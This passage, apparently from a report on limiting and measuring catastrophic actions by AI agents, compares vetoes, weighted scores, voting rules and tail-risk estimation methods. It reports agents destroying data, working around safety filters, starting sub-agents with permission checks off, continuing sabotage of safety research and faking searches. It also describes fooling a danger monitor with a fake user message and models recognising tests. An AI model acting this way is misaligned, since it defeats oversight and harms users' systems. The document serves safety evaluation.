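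With a yearly limit, the permitted rate falls as the work increases. Suppose the organisation accepts an expected ten catastrophic actions a year:

| Tasks a year | Highest permitted tail rate | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | A |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | B |
| 200,000 | 5 in 100,000 | D |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | C |

A yearly limit solves part of the problem Anthropic described with its mountain guide, where a safer agent leads to more exposure. An organisation that responds to a lower tail rate by using its agent more will reach the limit sooner. To account for greater severity as well, it would have to count one catastrophic action on an important system as several.

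If the yearly limit applies to each configuration separately, a company that runs ten of them gets ten allowances. A limit on the whole company prevents this, but ten small companies could still together cause ten times as much harm as one large company under the same limit. Only a regulator or an industry body could control the total harm across companies.

An organisation can limit the chance of each kind of catastrophe separately, or the chance that any of them happens. Charnes and colleagues distinguish these as individual and joint chance constraints. If the organisation sets separate limits of 1 in 10,000 per task for deleted data, leaked passwords and unauthorised payments, the chance that a task causes at least one of these can be as high as 3 in 10,000.

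A yearly limit can apply either to the expected number of catastrophic actions or to the chance of having any at all, and the two can favour different configurations. Suppose B has the shared flaw described earlier, which causes all its catastrophic actions in one year out of ten, while C's are independent. In any given year, the chance of at least one is 10% for B and 63% for C. A 20% limit on that chance would permit B and exclude C, even though B causes ten times as many catastrophic actions in the long run. Limiting the chance of any catastrophe makes most sense when the first one would destroy the organisation or be intolerable to the public. For damage that a company can survive and repair, such as a lost database, it is better to limit the expected number and the risk to each customer.

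### Choosing the number

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways that other industries set limits on risk. One is to state an absolute figure. American aviation guidance says that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

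Such figures require knowledge that developers of AI agents do not yet have. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can often specify in advance how a system might fail, while advanced AI systems work in open-ended environments and can fail in ways nobody anticipated. AI companies' own limits mostly concern a model's capabilities, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company for not stating the maximum risk it accepts.

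A second approach is to require that a new system be no more dangerous than the one it replaces. European transport regulation has a principle of this kind, known by its French initials as GAMAB. This approach avoids arguments about how safe is enough, and it suits an organisation that already has good records of its employees' mistakes. But a system that is no more dangerous per task may still cause more harm if it does more tasks. Suppose employees do 10,000 tasks a year and make a catastrophic mistake in 2 of them. If B makes such a mistake in only 1 of every 10,000 tasks but does 100,000 tasks a year, the expected number of catastrophic mistakes rises from two a year to ten.

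The standard can also loosen when the baseline changes. Ziosi and colleagues report that some AI developers compare a new model with human performance, some with their own previous model, and some with a competitor's. A company that uses B could switch to A as soon as a rival sold an agent with a tail rate of 1 in 1,000, and still say A is no worse than what is on the market. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which risk across the whole industry rises without anyone noticing. Keeping one baseline fixed prevents this, but the baseline is then an absolute figure taken from past experience.

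The third approach is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An organisation can combine this with an upper limit that no configuration may exceed. This removes the main weakness of the threshold rule, because being safer than the limit now counts. Suppose the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. All four configurations pass, and the organisation then asks whether each further reduction in risk is worth the successful tasks it would lose. Moving from A to B loses 44 successful tasks for each catastrophic action prevented, and moving from B to C loses 667.

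To decide what is reasonable, the organisation needs a value for L and must decide how far the value of the tasks it gives up may exceed the harm it prevents. If L is 100 and it accepts a loss of up to three times the harm prevented, it will give up as many as 300 tasks to prevent one catastrophic action, and it chooses B. If it accepts a loss of up to ten times the harm, it will give up as many as 1,000 tasks, and it chooses C.

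## What does a veto add?

A fixed limit on the tail rate already works as a veto, because it rules out any configuration that exceeds it, whatever the mean score. Most organisations have several conditions of this kind. An agent may have to keep out of certain folders, protect passwords and stay within a budget, and a security team or a customer may have the right to reject the agent. The effect of a veto depends on whether it applies to one action, one test run or a whole configuration.

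### Actions, test runs and configurations

A veto on actions is a checkpoint between an agent's decision to act and the action itself. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing a medication order. If the patient's medication list is out of date, the agent must refresh it before the order can go ahead, and a qualified clinician must then approve the order before a deadline. A check that returns no answer counts as failed, and good results on other checks cannot make up for a failed one.

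Checkpoints like these are part of a configuration's safeguards, so adding one creates a new configuration. Suppose a checkpoint stops 95% of A's catastrophic actions and wrongly blocks 3% of its successful tasks. A's mean score falls from 90% to 87.3% and its tail rate from 100 to 5 in 100,000. The new configuration beats B on both criteria and beats D on mean score with the same tail rate. A veto on actions can therefore add a better configuration to the list, which a veto on configurations cannot do because it only removes options.

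Under a veto, a run counts as a success only if the agent finishes the task without doing damage. OpenAI scores its test of destructive actions this way. The test puts a user's changes and data where the agent could overwrite them and checks whether it does. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, but both scored 0.44 for finishing the task correctly without overwriting anything. If these scores are shares of runs, Sol did damage in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%, and both scored 0.44 because Sol finished a larger share of the runs in which it did no damage.

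The veto applies within each run, but averaging the runs still lets good ones make up for bad ones. In the running example, a run that finishes its task and also deletes a database would score 0 instead of 1, which amounts to an L of 1, so A would still win easily. A combined score like this is useful for comparing agents on tasks with many traps if the avoidance score appears beside it, as it does in OpenAI's report.

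A veto on a configuration keeps it out of use. This also protects against harms that no checkpoint would catch, but the organisation gives up all the tasks the configuration would have completed successfully. If the veto is based on a single failed run, it may exclude a good configuration because of bad luck.

### How ELECTRE uses a veto

Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, developed the best-known method with vetoes in the mid-1960s. Roy's colleagues at the consultancy SEMA had run into problems with weighted sums while advising firms on new activities. The method, ELECTRE, compares options in pairs and tests whether there is a good enough case that one is at least as good as the other. If so, the first option "outranks" the second. In a version with veto thresholds, the steps are:

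1. **Concordance.** Add up the weights of all the criteria on which option a is at least as good as option b.
2. **Majority.** Check whether this sum reaches a required level.
3. **Discordance.** Look at the criteria on which a is worse. If it is worse on any of them by more than that criterion's veto threshold, a does not outrank b, however large the majority.
4. **Shortlist.** Find a set of options in which none outranks another, and which contains, for every option left out, at least one that outranks it.

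Suppose the mean score has a weight of 0.6, the tail rate 0.4, and the required majority is 0.6. A has a better mean score than B, so its concordance is 0.6, which meets the required majority, and without a veto A outranks B. The weights work like votes, not exchange rates, so A would have the same majority if its mean score were only a tenth of a point higher than B's.

With a veto threshold of 50 in 100,000 for the tail rate, A no longer outranks B, because A's tail rate is higher by 90 in 100,000. B does not outrank A either, because its concordance is only 0.4. The veto also stops A from outranking C and D, while B outranks both. The shortlist is therefore A and B, and the organisation still has to choose between them.

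ELECTRE's veto blocks the claim that A is better, but it does not exclude A. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the comparisons that need more discussion, but too weak for an organisation that wants to keep dangerous agents out of use.

Because the veto depends on the difference between tail rates, it can also fail to rule out any option when all of them are dangerous. Suppose the only candidates are A and a new configuration, G, with a mean score of 92% and a tail rate of 140 in 100,000. The gap in tail rate is 40 in 100,000, so there is no veto, and G outranks A. A fixed limit of 50 in 100,000 would reject both. The veto can't reject an option that this fixed limit would accept, because tail rates are never negative, so an option that is worse than another by more than 50 in 100,000 must itself be above the limit.

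The method does avoid the circle among X, Y and Z, the three candidates whose tail rates were 1, 2 and 3 in 100,000. With a veto threshold of 1.5 in 100,000, Y outranks X and Z outranks Y, but neither X nor Z outranks the other. The shortlist is X and Z, without Y, the compromise between them. The organisation may not have wanted to exclude Y.

### When a weighted score amounts to a set of vetoes

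Many checkpoints combine several warning signals into one score. Zabolotnii criticises an introductory example from TypeSafe, a vendor of AI evaluators. The example gives three probabilities the weights 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and quarantines a message when the weighted total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for login details adds only 0.38 to the total, so it gets through if nothing else looks wrong. Another TypeSafe guide sets a separate threshold for each hazard.

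Lowering the threshold far enough turns the score into a set of vetoes. Suppose each signal m is either 0 (no warning) or 1 (warning), and the rule refuses an action when:

0.45m₁ + 0.30m₂ + 0.25m₃ ≥ τ

With vetoes, any single warning is enough for a refusal. There are three cases to compare:

- If there is no warning, the sum is 0, which is below any positive threshold, so both rules allow the action.
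- If there is a warning and τ is at most 0.25, both rules refuse the action, because every warning adds at least 0.25.
- If τ is above 0.25, an action that triggers only the third warning scores 0.25. The score allows it and the veto refuses it.

The two rules therefore agree on every action exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Zabolotnii proves this for any number of signals with positive weights, as long as each signal sometimes gives the only warning.

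Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, reaches the same condition by adding up passes instead of warnings. Each check scores 1 if it approves an action and 0 if it vetoes it, and the action goes ahead if the weighted sum reaches a threshold. A veto fails when the remaining checks can reach the threshold without the one that objects. The most they can score is their combined weight, called the leave-one-out sum, which is largest when the objecting check has the smallest weight. So every veto holds exactly when:

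threshold > total weight − smallest weight

If three checks each have a weight of 1, the largest leave-one-out sum is 2. A threshold of 2.5 therefore preserves every veto, but a threshold of 2 lets any two checks overrule the third. An earlier draft of Besanson's paper claimed that every score of this general type could overrule a veto, until an independent review found this counterexample.

In the example with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the passes must total more than 0.75. Since the weights add up to 1, this means the warnings must total less than 0.25.

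The equivalence no longer holds when checks give graded scores. With three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.5, an action that scores 0.8 on every check totals 2.4 and is refused, although no check vetoed it. Lowering the threshold to 2 would allow that action, but would also allow one with two perfect scores and a veto. Besanson examined three checks with five possible verdicts each, from full approval to a block. Of the 125 combinations, 98 contain a verdict that should stop the action. With the worst weights and threshold tested, 48 of those 98 passed.

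Even with yes-or-no signals, a score can stop working as a set of vetoes when someone adds a signal. If the threshold is 0.25 and the new signal has a weight of 0.1, its warning alone can't stop anything. Separate vetoes avoid this problem because they have no weights to keep consistent.

### The runtime assurance study

Zabolotnii compared these rules on 174 invented file changes by a coding agent. Half were harmful, and of these, 63 should have been blocked and 24 sent to a person for review. The harmful changes included hiding a password in encoded text, writing outside the permitted folder through a link, and marking tests to be skipped. The other half were similar but harmless. The vetoes and the scores used the same three detectors, for forbidden locations, secrets and weakened tests. A simpler rule checked only the stated file path and the format of the change.

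| Rule | Allowed, should be blocked (of 63) | Allowed, should be reviewed (of 24) | Harmless but refused (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score with TypeSafe's example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score tuned in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Path and format check | 38 | 24 | 0 |

At the example settings, no single warning could reach the 0.6 threshold, so the score stopped only seven changes, all renamed tests that triggered two detectors. The tuned score made the same decision as the vetoes in every case. Of the 114 combinations of weights and threshold that Zabolotnii tried, 30 matched the vetoes, and all 30 had a threshold of 0.25 or less. A team that knows the condition could choose such a threshold without tuning.

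The zeros in the table overstate how well the detectors work. In a first run, the vetoes allowed seven of the 24 changes that needed review, and Zabolotnii then improved the detectors and retested them on the same cases. For a fairer test, a model from another developer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote 124 new cases after seeing only the policy and a public description of the checks. This time the vetoes allowed 35 of 79 harmful changes and refused one of 45 harmless ones. The tuned score allowed the same 35 harmful changes, and the score with the example settings allowed 78.

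Nineteen of the 35 misses were not real failures of detection. Two resulted from a fault in the test setup, 11 contained dummy passwords that the detector ignores by design, and six weakened tests in a way that a different check should catch. That left 16 real misses among 62 relevant cases, or 26%. Seven involved passwords written in unusual ways, such as inside a web address or split over several lines. Eight switched off tests in a way the detector did not cover, and one disguised a file path with unusual characters.

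Two smaller tests examined how checks work over time. In 18 scripted sequences, the full system made the expected decision every time, compared with 12 times for a version that used only the current state of the checks and 13 for one that accepted old approvals after the context or the policy had changed. In 24 simulated episodes of merging code, the system's decisions on all 72 attempted actions matched the labels from two separate sessions of the same language model, GPT-6 Sol. A separately written system with the same features also matched every label. These results support tying each approval to a particular version of an action, but they come from invented cases and do not show how often real agents would get past the checks.

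### A hazard without a detector

Vetoes and weighted scores can only combine the warnings that detectors give. If no detector reacts to a harmful action, every signal is 0 and both rules allow it. Besanson found the same in simulated purchasing decisions with checks for permission, budget and data quality. None of the checks could detect a wrong but plausible price, and combining them did not help.

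Detector quality may therefore matter more than the choice of rule. If a checkpoint on A missed 35 of every 79 catastrophic actions, A's catastrophic failure rate would fall only to 44 in 100,000, still more than four times B's.

Even a strictly enforced veto can fail if an attacker fools a detector that otherwise works. Zabolotnii cites a test by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a system paused an agent whenever a language model rated its action at least 3 out of 10 for danger. When the testers added a fake message from the user, the average rating of one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs it fell below 3, too low to trigger a pause.

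### When a check repairs an action

Some checks correct an action instead of refusing it, and the correction can invalidate another check's approval. In one of Besanson's simulated orders, a faulty price made the order appear to be worth 31.06, below the agent's spending limit of 35.54, so the permission check approved it. The data check then corrected the price, which raised the order's value to 40.02. Unless the permission check runs again, the agent places an order above its limit.

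Besanson set the limits in this experiment to produce such conflicts, and 239 of 10,164 decisions in one run went wrong in this way. Running every check again on the corrected action removed the violations in all 30 repetitions of the experiment. Correcting the price before reducing an order to fit the budget gave a different result from correcting it afterwards in 86 of 243 combinations, so an organisation that lets its checks repair actions has to specify the sequence of repairs as well as the vetoes.

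### Ranking the options that remain

Vetoes only remove options, so an organisation still needs a rule for choosing among the rest. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, compared four such rules in simulated drug design. A GFlowNet is a network that generates candidates with a probability proportional to their reward. Here each candidate had a score for every shape that a protein can take, and a veto excluded any candidate that would bind to a forbidden shape. The vetoes removed the same 15.1% of candidates under every rule:

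| Rule for combining the scores | Probability of a satisfactory candidate | Effective number of different candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst scores, a form of CVaR | 43.3% | 153 |
| Lowest score | 43.4% | 153 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 31.7% | 165 |
| Desirability (treats all very good scores as equal) | 50.2% | 52 |

The choice of rule mattered a lot even with identical vetoes. The geometric mean did worst on the first measure because it multiplies the scores, which lets a high score partly make up for a low one. Desirability did best, but concentrated on a third as many candidates.

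The study also found a disadvantage to never letting a high score offset a low one. In another version of the problem, candidates had to reach a minimum combined score. The first two rules then gave 89.6% of candidates the same tiny reward, compared with about 39% for the other two. A near miss could therefore get no more reward than a candidate that fell far short, and a network that learned only from its own attempts could get stuck among these candidates. A developer who trains an agent on vetoed test runs could face a similar problem, although the study used artificial scores and no real chemistry.

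### False alarms and the power to block

False alarms add up across vetoes just as small risks add up across tasks. Ten independent vetoes with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each stop about 1% of harmless actions. If an agent takes 50 actions in a task, there are 500 chances of a false alarm, and about 39% of tasks have at least one. At 100,000 tasks a year, about 39,000 are interrupted and must be retried, handled by a person or abandoned. In the medication example, a false alarm also delays a patient's treatment.

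Each veto over a configuration also gives its holder power over everyone else. If A is already in use and every department must agree to replace it, the engineers who like its high output can keep it by refusing B, C and D. A veto makes an organisation safer only if what happens when people fail to agree is safe. A veto holder can also ask for unrelated favours in return for consent. A security team that is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for finished tasks has a reason to refuse too often.

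Zabolotnii's system limits this power by specifying in advance who may refuse, the deadline for refusing, and who is responsible for a safe fallback. If no qualified reviewer is available, the action waits or stops. This prevents approval by default, but a shortage of reviewers then has the same effect as a veto.

### When unanimity is worth it

When a committee must be unanimous, every member has a veto. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, work out how many of a committee's n members should have to approve a proposal. Their answer depends on how often members approve good and bad proposals, how strongly their errors are correlated, and a number κ:

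κ = (odds that a proposal is bad) × (cost of accepting a bad one ÷ cost of rejecting a good one)

They prove that a higher κ never calls for a more lenient rule. Suppose five independent reviewers each approve 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones:

| Approvals needed | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Best when κ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 94% | 10% | 0.19 to 2.3 |
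| Four of five | 74% | 1.6% | 2.3 to 28 |
| All five | 33% | 0.1% | above 28 |

Requiring all five approvals instead of four blocks most of the bad proposals that four would let through, but also more than half of the good ones. Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 is catastrophic, and rejecting a good action loses one successful task. Unanimity is the best of these rules only if L exceeds about 28,000. If an earlier filter sends the committee only suspicious actions, of which one in 20 is catastrophic, the threshold falls to about 530. Unanimity therefore makes more sense for a few risky actions, such as deleting a database, than for everything an agent does.

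These figures assume the reviewers make independent errors, but language models' errors are correlated. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on facts, mathematical solutions, code and common misconceptions. Pairs of open-weight models from different families had an average error correlation of about 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the underlying judgements move together completely. Repeated votes by the same model had a median correlation of 1.00.

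If the five reviewers had a correlation of 0.6, requiring unanimity would let through about 5% of bad proposals instead of 0.1%, and about 55% of good ones instead of 33%. Five copies of one model would behave almost like a single reviewer and accept about 25% of bad proposals. If errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than approval by eight of nine reviewers, because complete agreement may reflect a shared blind spot.

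Choosing the number of approvals to minimize expected loss also beat a simple majority on new cases from the same four tasks. It reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on the researchers' scale when they ignored the correlations, and to 50.77 when they took them into account. The tests covered only values of κ from 0.25 to 4, so they did not include stakes high enough for unanimity to be best in the example.

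## How can rare catastrophic actions be measured before deployment?

Every rule so far uses the tail rates of A, B, C and D as if they were known. In practice an organisation has to estimate them, and the obvious way is to run each configuration on many sample tasks and count its catastrophic actions.

### Counting failures

As before, the probability of no catastrophic action in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the tail rate. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the tail rate after a clean test:

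(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

A configuration with a tail rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. Supporting a bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a catastrophic action. A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000, which is three times as many tasks as the organisation has in a year.

Many teams can afford only a much shorter test, and might reject any configuration that takes one catastrophic action in 2,000 runs. The table shows how often each configuration would pass this veto and two stricter ones:

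| Runs without a catastrophic action | Rate that a pass supports | A passes | B passes | C passes | D passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 | 13.5% | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% | 61% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Practically never | 5% | 74% | 22% |

With 2,000 runs, the veto lets A through 13.5% of the time and rejects B 18% of the time. A pass shows only that the rate of catastrophic actions is probably below 1 in 667, and even A's rate is lower than that. A 30,000-run test stops A but also rejects good configurations. B, whose rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, would fail it 95% of the time, and C, whose rate is a tenth of the limit, would fail it about a quarter of the time.

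Stopping at the first failure causes much of the trouble. If the organisation instead completes 10,000 runs and rejects a configuration only for five or more catastrophic actions, A passes 3% of the time and B is wrongly rejected only 0.4% of the time. This test still can't distinguish B from C, because B would take about one catastrophic action and C most likely none. Distinguishing them takes roughly ten times as many runs.

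The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the real ones. Suppose a team reaches 30,000 runs by repeating 100 tasks 300 times each, and one real task in 1,000 contains a trap that leads the agent to delete data. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100 tasks contains the trap, in which case repeating them won't reveal it. A tail rate is the probability that the agent does something catastrophic on a task, averaged over all the tasks it will meet. Researchers have found ways to estimate those probabilities, and how they vary across tasks, with fewer runs.

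### Making failures more common, then correcting for it

Testing one answer per task reveals little about rare failures and can make models with different risks look equally safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

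Since 10,000 answers per request is expensive, the group used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. The researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They sample from this unsafe version and scale the results back down:

estimated probability = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over k sampled answers

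Here h(x) is 1 if a judge rates answer x as harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, each time it gives that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can. It is precise only if the two versions fail in similar ways, so the researchers mix the original's probabilities into the unsafe version's and can switch to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

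An organisation that rents a closed model usually can't use this method, which requires access to the model's activations and output probabilities. The experiments also covered only single answers, while an agent may take dozens of steps before it deletes a database. Multiplying the ratio p/q across all those steps can make the estimate unstable. Anyone who tests a deliberately unsafe agent also has to make sure it can't reach a real system.

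Even an exact probability of harm for one request may not apply to a similar one. Angell and colleagues found that innocent changes in wording could shift it by several orders of magnitude. An organisation therefore also needs to know how the risk varies across tasks, including tasks much rarer than any in its test.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest test tasks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast the worst tasks in a large deployment from a small test in which nothing went wrong. For each test query, they use the model's output probabilities to estimate a failure probability p, which can be done even if all its actual answers were harmless. They then base the forecast on how p rises among the riskiest queries.

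The forecast rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, under which the risk scores follow a straight line:

score = −log(−log p)

log(share of queries with a higher score) ≈ a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. If one task in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%, the line predicts a probability of at least 4.6% for one task in 10,000 and at least 12.9% for one in 100,000. The test may have included no task that dangerous.

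In forecasts of misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals, the group used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes and models, forecasts were that close 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten because some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

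In another experiment, which came closer to the behaviour of agents, the researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in different jobs. They asked the model to choose between two actions, one of them bad, such as increasing its own power. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad action the more likely choice. The model's answers to these multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does with real tools.

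A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can be a useful warning, but A and B differ by only a factor of ten, as do B and C. An organisation could therefore rank these configurations wrongly even if the method performs as reported. The forecast also depends heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and it assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same mix.

### Training an agent to fail predictably

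The forecast can be far off if deployment includes a rare kind of task that the test lacks. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) checked the forecast on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. They defined risk as the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

They trace the error to three sources. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, and this effect differs between models only in scale. A tail that curves away from the line can make the forecast too high or too low. Leaving a kind of task out of the test makes the forecast too low, and no forecaster can correct for this if the common tasks carry little information about the rare ones.

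Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During extra training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small group that represents the test and a large group that represents deployment. They fit the line to the highest scores in the small group, measure how far the highest scores in the large group fall from it, and train the model to reduce that distance. A model could reduce the distance by becoming riskier on ordinary tasks, so the training applies a correction only when it would lower a task's risk.

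This was tested on language models that had to keep a password secret and on simulated agents that had to avoid rare traps on a grid. The squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 on the grid, so typical errors were about eight and four times smaller. The worst-case risk fell about as much as it did with training aimed directly at lowering risk. But on the grid, direct training for better results improved the forecast by a similar amount, so the special training had a clear advantage only in the password game. A gentler version reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a median factor of 3.3.

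This is a tool for developers, since an organisation that buys finished agents can't retrain them. The tool also can't be expected to help with a kind of task that is missing even from the large training set. But predictability still matters to a buyer who sets a limit on risk. If two agents have the same estimated tail rate below that limit, the one with the smaller margin of error is less likely to exceed it.

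### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI addresses the choice of test tasks by taking them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow this, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next response.
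3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds with graders, which are language models with fixed instructions, and state the expected rate per 100,000 responses.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, which tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

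The simulation was good at predicting which problems would get better or worse. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly for 12 of 13, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, a collection of deliberately difficult prompts. But its estimates of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave were no more accurate on average than assuming the same rates as its predecessor, partly because many rates had hardly changed. The simulation's estimates were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

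The simulation's largest error concerned GPT-5.4 sometimes using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulated and real systems, which they regard as a fixable engineering problem.

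OpenAI used an improved version before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast, for example, that 8.6 in every 100,000 responses would break its harassment policy. To check the simulation's realism, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the results with the model's original behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT. These figures measure how well the simulation reproduces a known model, so they exclude any error from changes in what users ask of a new one.

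Agents are harder to replay because their tools change the world outside the conversation. OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools. This simulator can consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only live services. In one test, GPT-5.4 judged which session in a pair was real and which was simulated. These resources raised the share of simulated sessions it chose as real from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 42%.

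OpenAI then grades the agent's behaviour on the 0-to-4 scale described earlier, where level 3 means a user would strongly object. Level 4 applies only when the action is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has seen it only in artificial tests of the monitor. The scale does not measure the size of the loss. Deleting one file from cloud storage without permission and deleting a company's only database could both be level 3, although L would be much larger for the database.

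OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The failure rate per response also differs from the rate per task, because a task can take many responses. Five failures in 100,000 responses looks like D's tail rate, but if each task takes 20 responses, it amounts to about 1 failure in 1,000 tasks, which is A's tail rate.

An organisation that already uses an agent could do the same with its own records by replaying last year's tasks with A, B, C and D in a safe copy of its systems. Outsiders without such records can use public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

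### Tests for destructive actions

Anthropic's test for destructive actions consists entirely of situations in which an agent might do serious damage, which are rare in a random sample of past work. For its June 2026 system card, Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Claude models had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or altering a production database. It cut each session just before the destructive step and let several models continue for up to eight actions. Claude Opus 4.7 simulated the tools and scored the results from 0 to 10 on qualities such as destructiveness and the scope of the damage.

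The choice of sessions could make the comparison unfair. Anthropic had found that a model is more likely to act destructively when it continues a session it began itself, because the test includes only sessions in which the original model went wrong. The researchers therefore used sessions from several models and averaged the results.

Claude Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, but its actions tended to have a wider impact, for instance by changing shared databases instead of local code. Both models were more destructive than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes such behaviour as rare in absolute terms, with 1% to 2% of sessions flagged. The test is designed to provoke destructive behaviour, and the flagged actions include less serious ones, such as bypassing an automatic check on code, so this share is not a tail rate as the term is used here.

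Anthropic's later figures come from monitoring real use inside the company. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Such figures go out of date quickly because each new version needs its own measurements. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the next versions in November.

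A test made of dangerous situations can yield a tail rate if the organisation also knows how common those situations are:

tail rate = share of tasks with a dangerous situation × probability of a catastrophic action in that situation

Suppose one task in 500 presents a dangerous situation, and an agent does catastrophic damage in 5% of those situations, so its tail rate is 1 in 10,000 tasks. A test of 600 dangerous situations would produce about 30 catastrophic actions, while an ordinary test would need 300,000 runs to produce as many. If the agent passed all 600, the 3/n bound would support a tail rate of at most 1 in 100,000.

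The saving holds only if the figure of one in 500 is right and every catastrophe comes from a situation of the kind tested. Sessions in which older models failed may not include the mistakes that a new model will make. Results also depend heavily on how a session starts. Anthropic's June card includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 never undermined AI safety research when it began the work itself. When it took over a session in which an agent was already undermining the research, it continued 14% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Estimating how often the model would do this in real use also requires knowing how often it would take over such a session.

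### Models that recognise a test

Every method so far assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but models can often tell which one they are in. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified nearly all sessions from six conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The six included public and private tests of coding, mathematics and honesty. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

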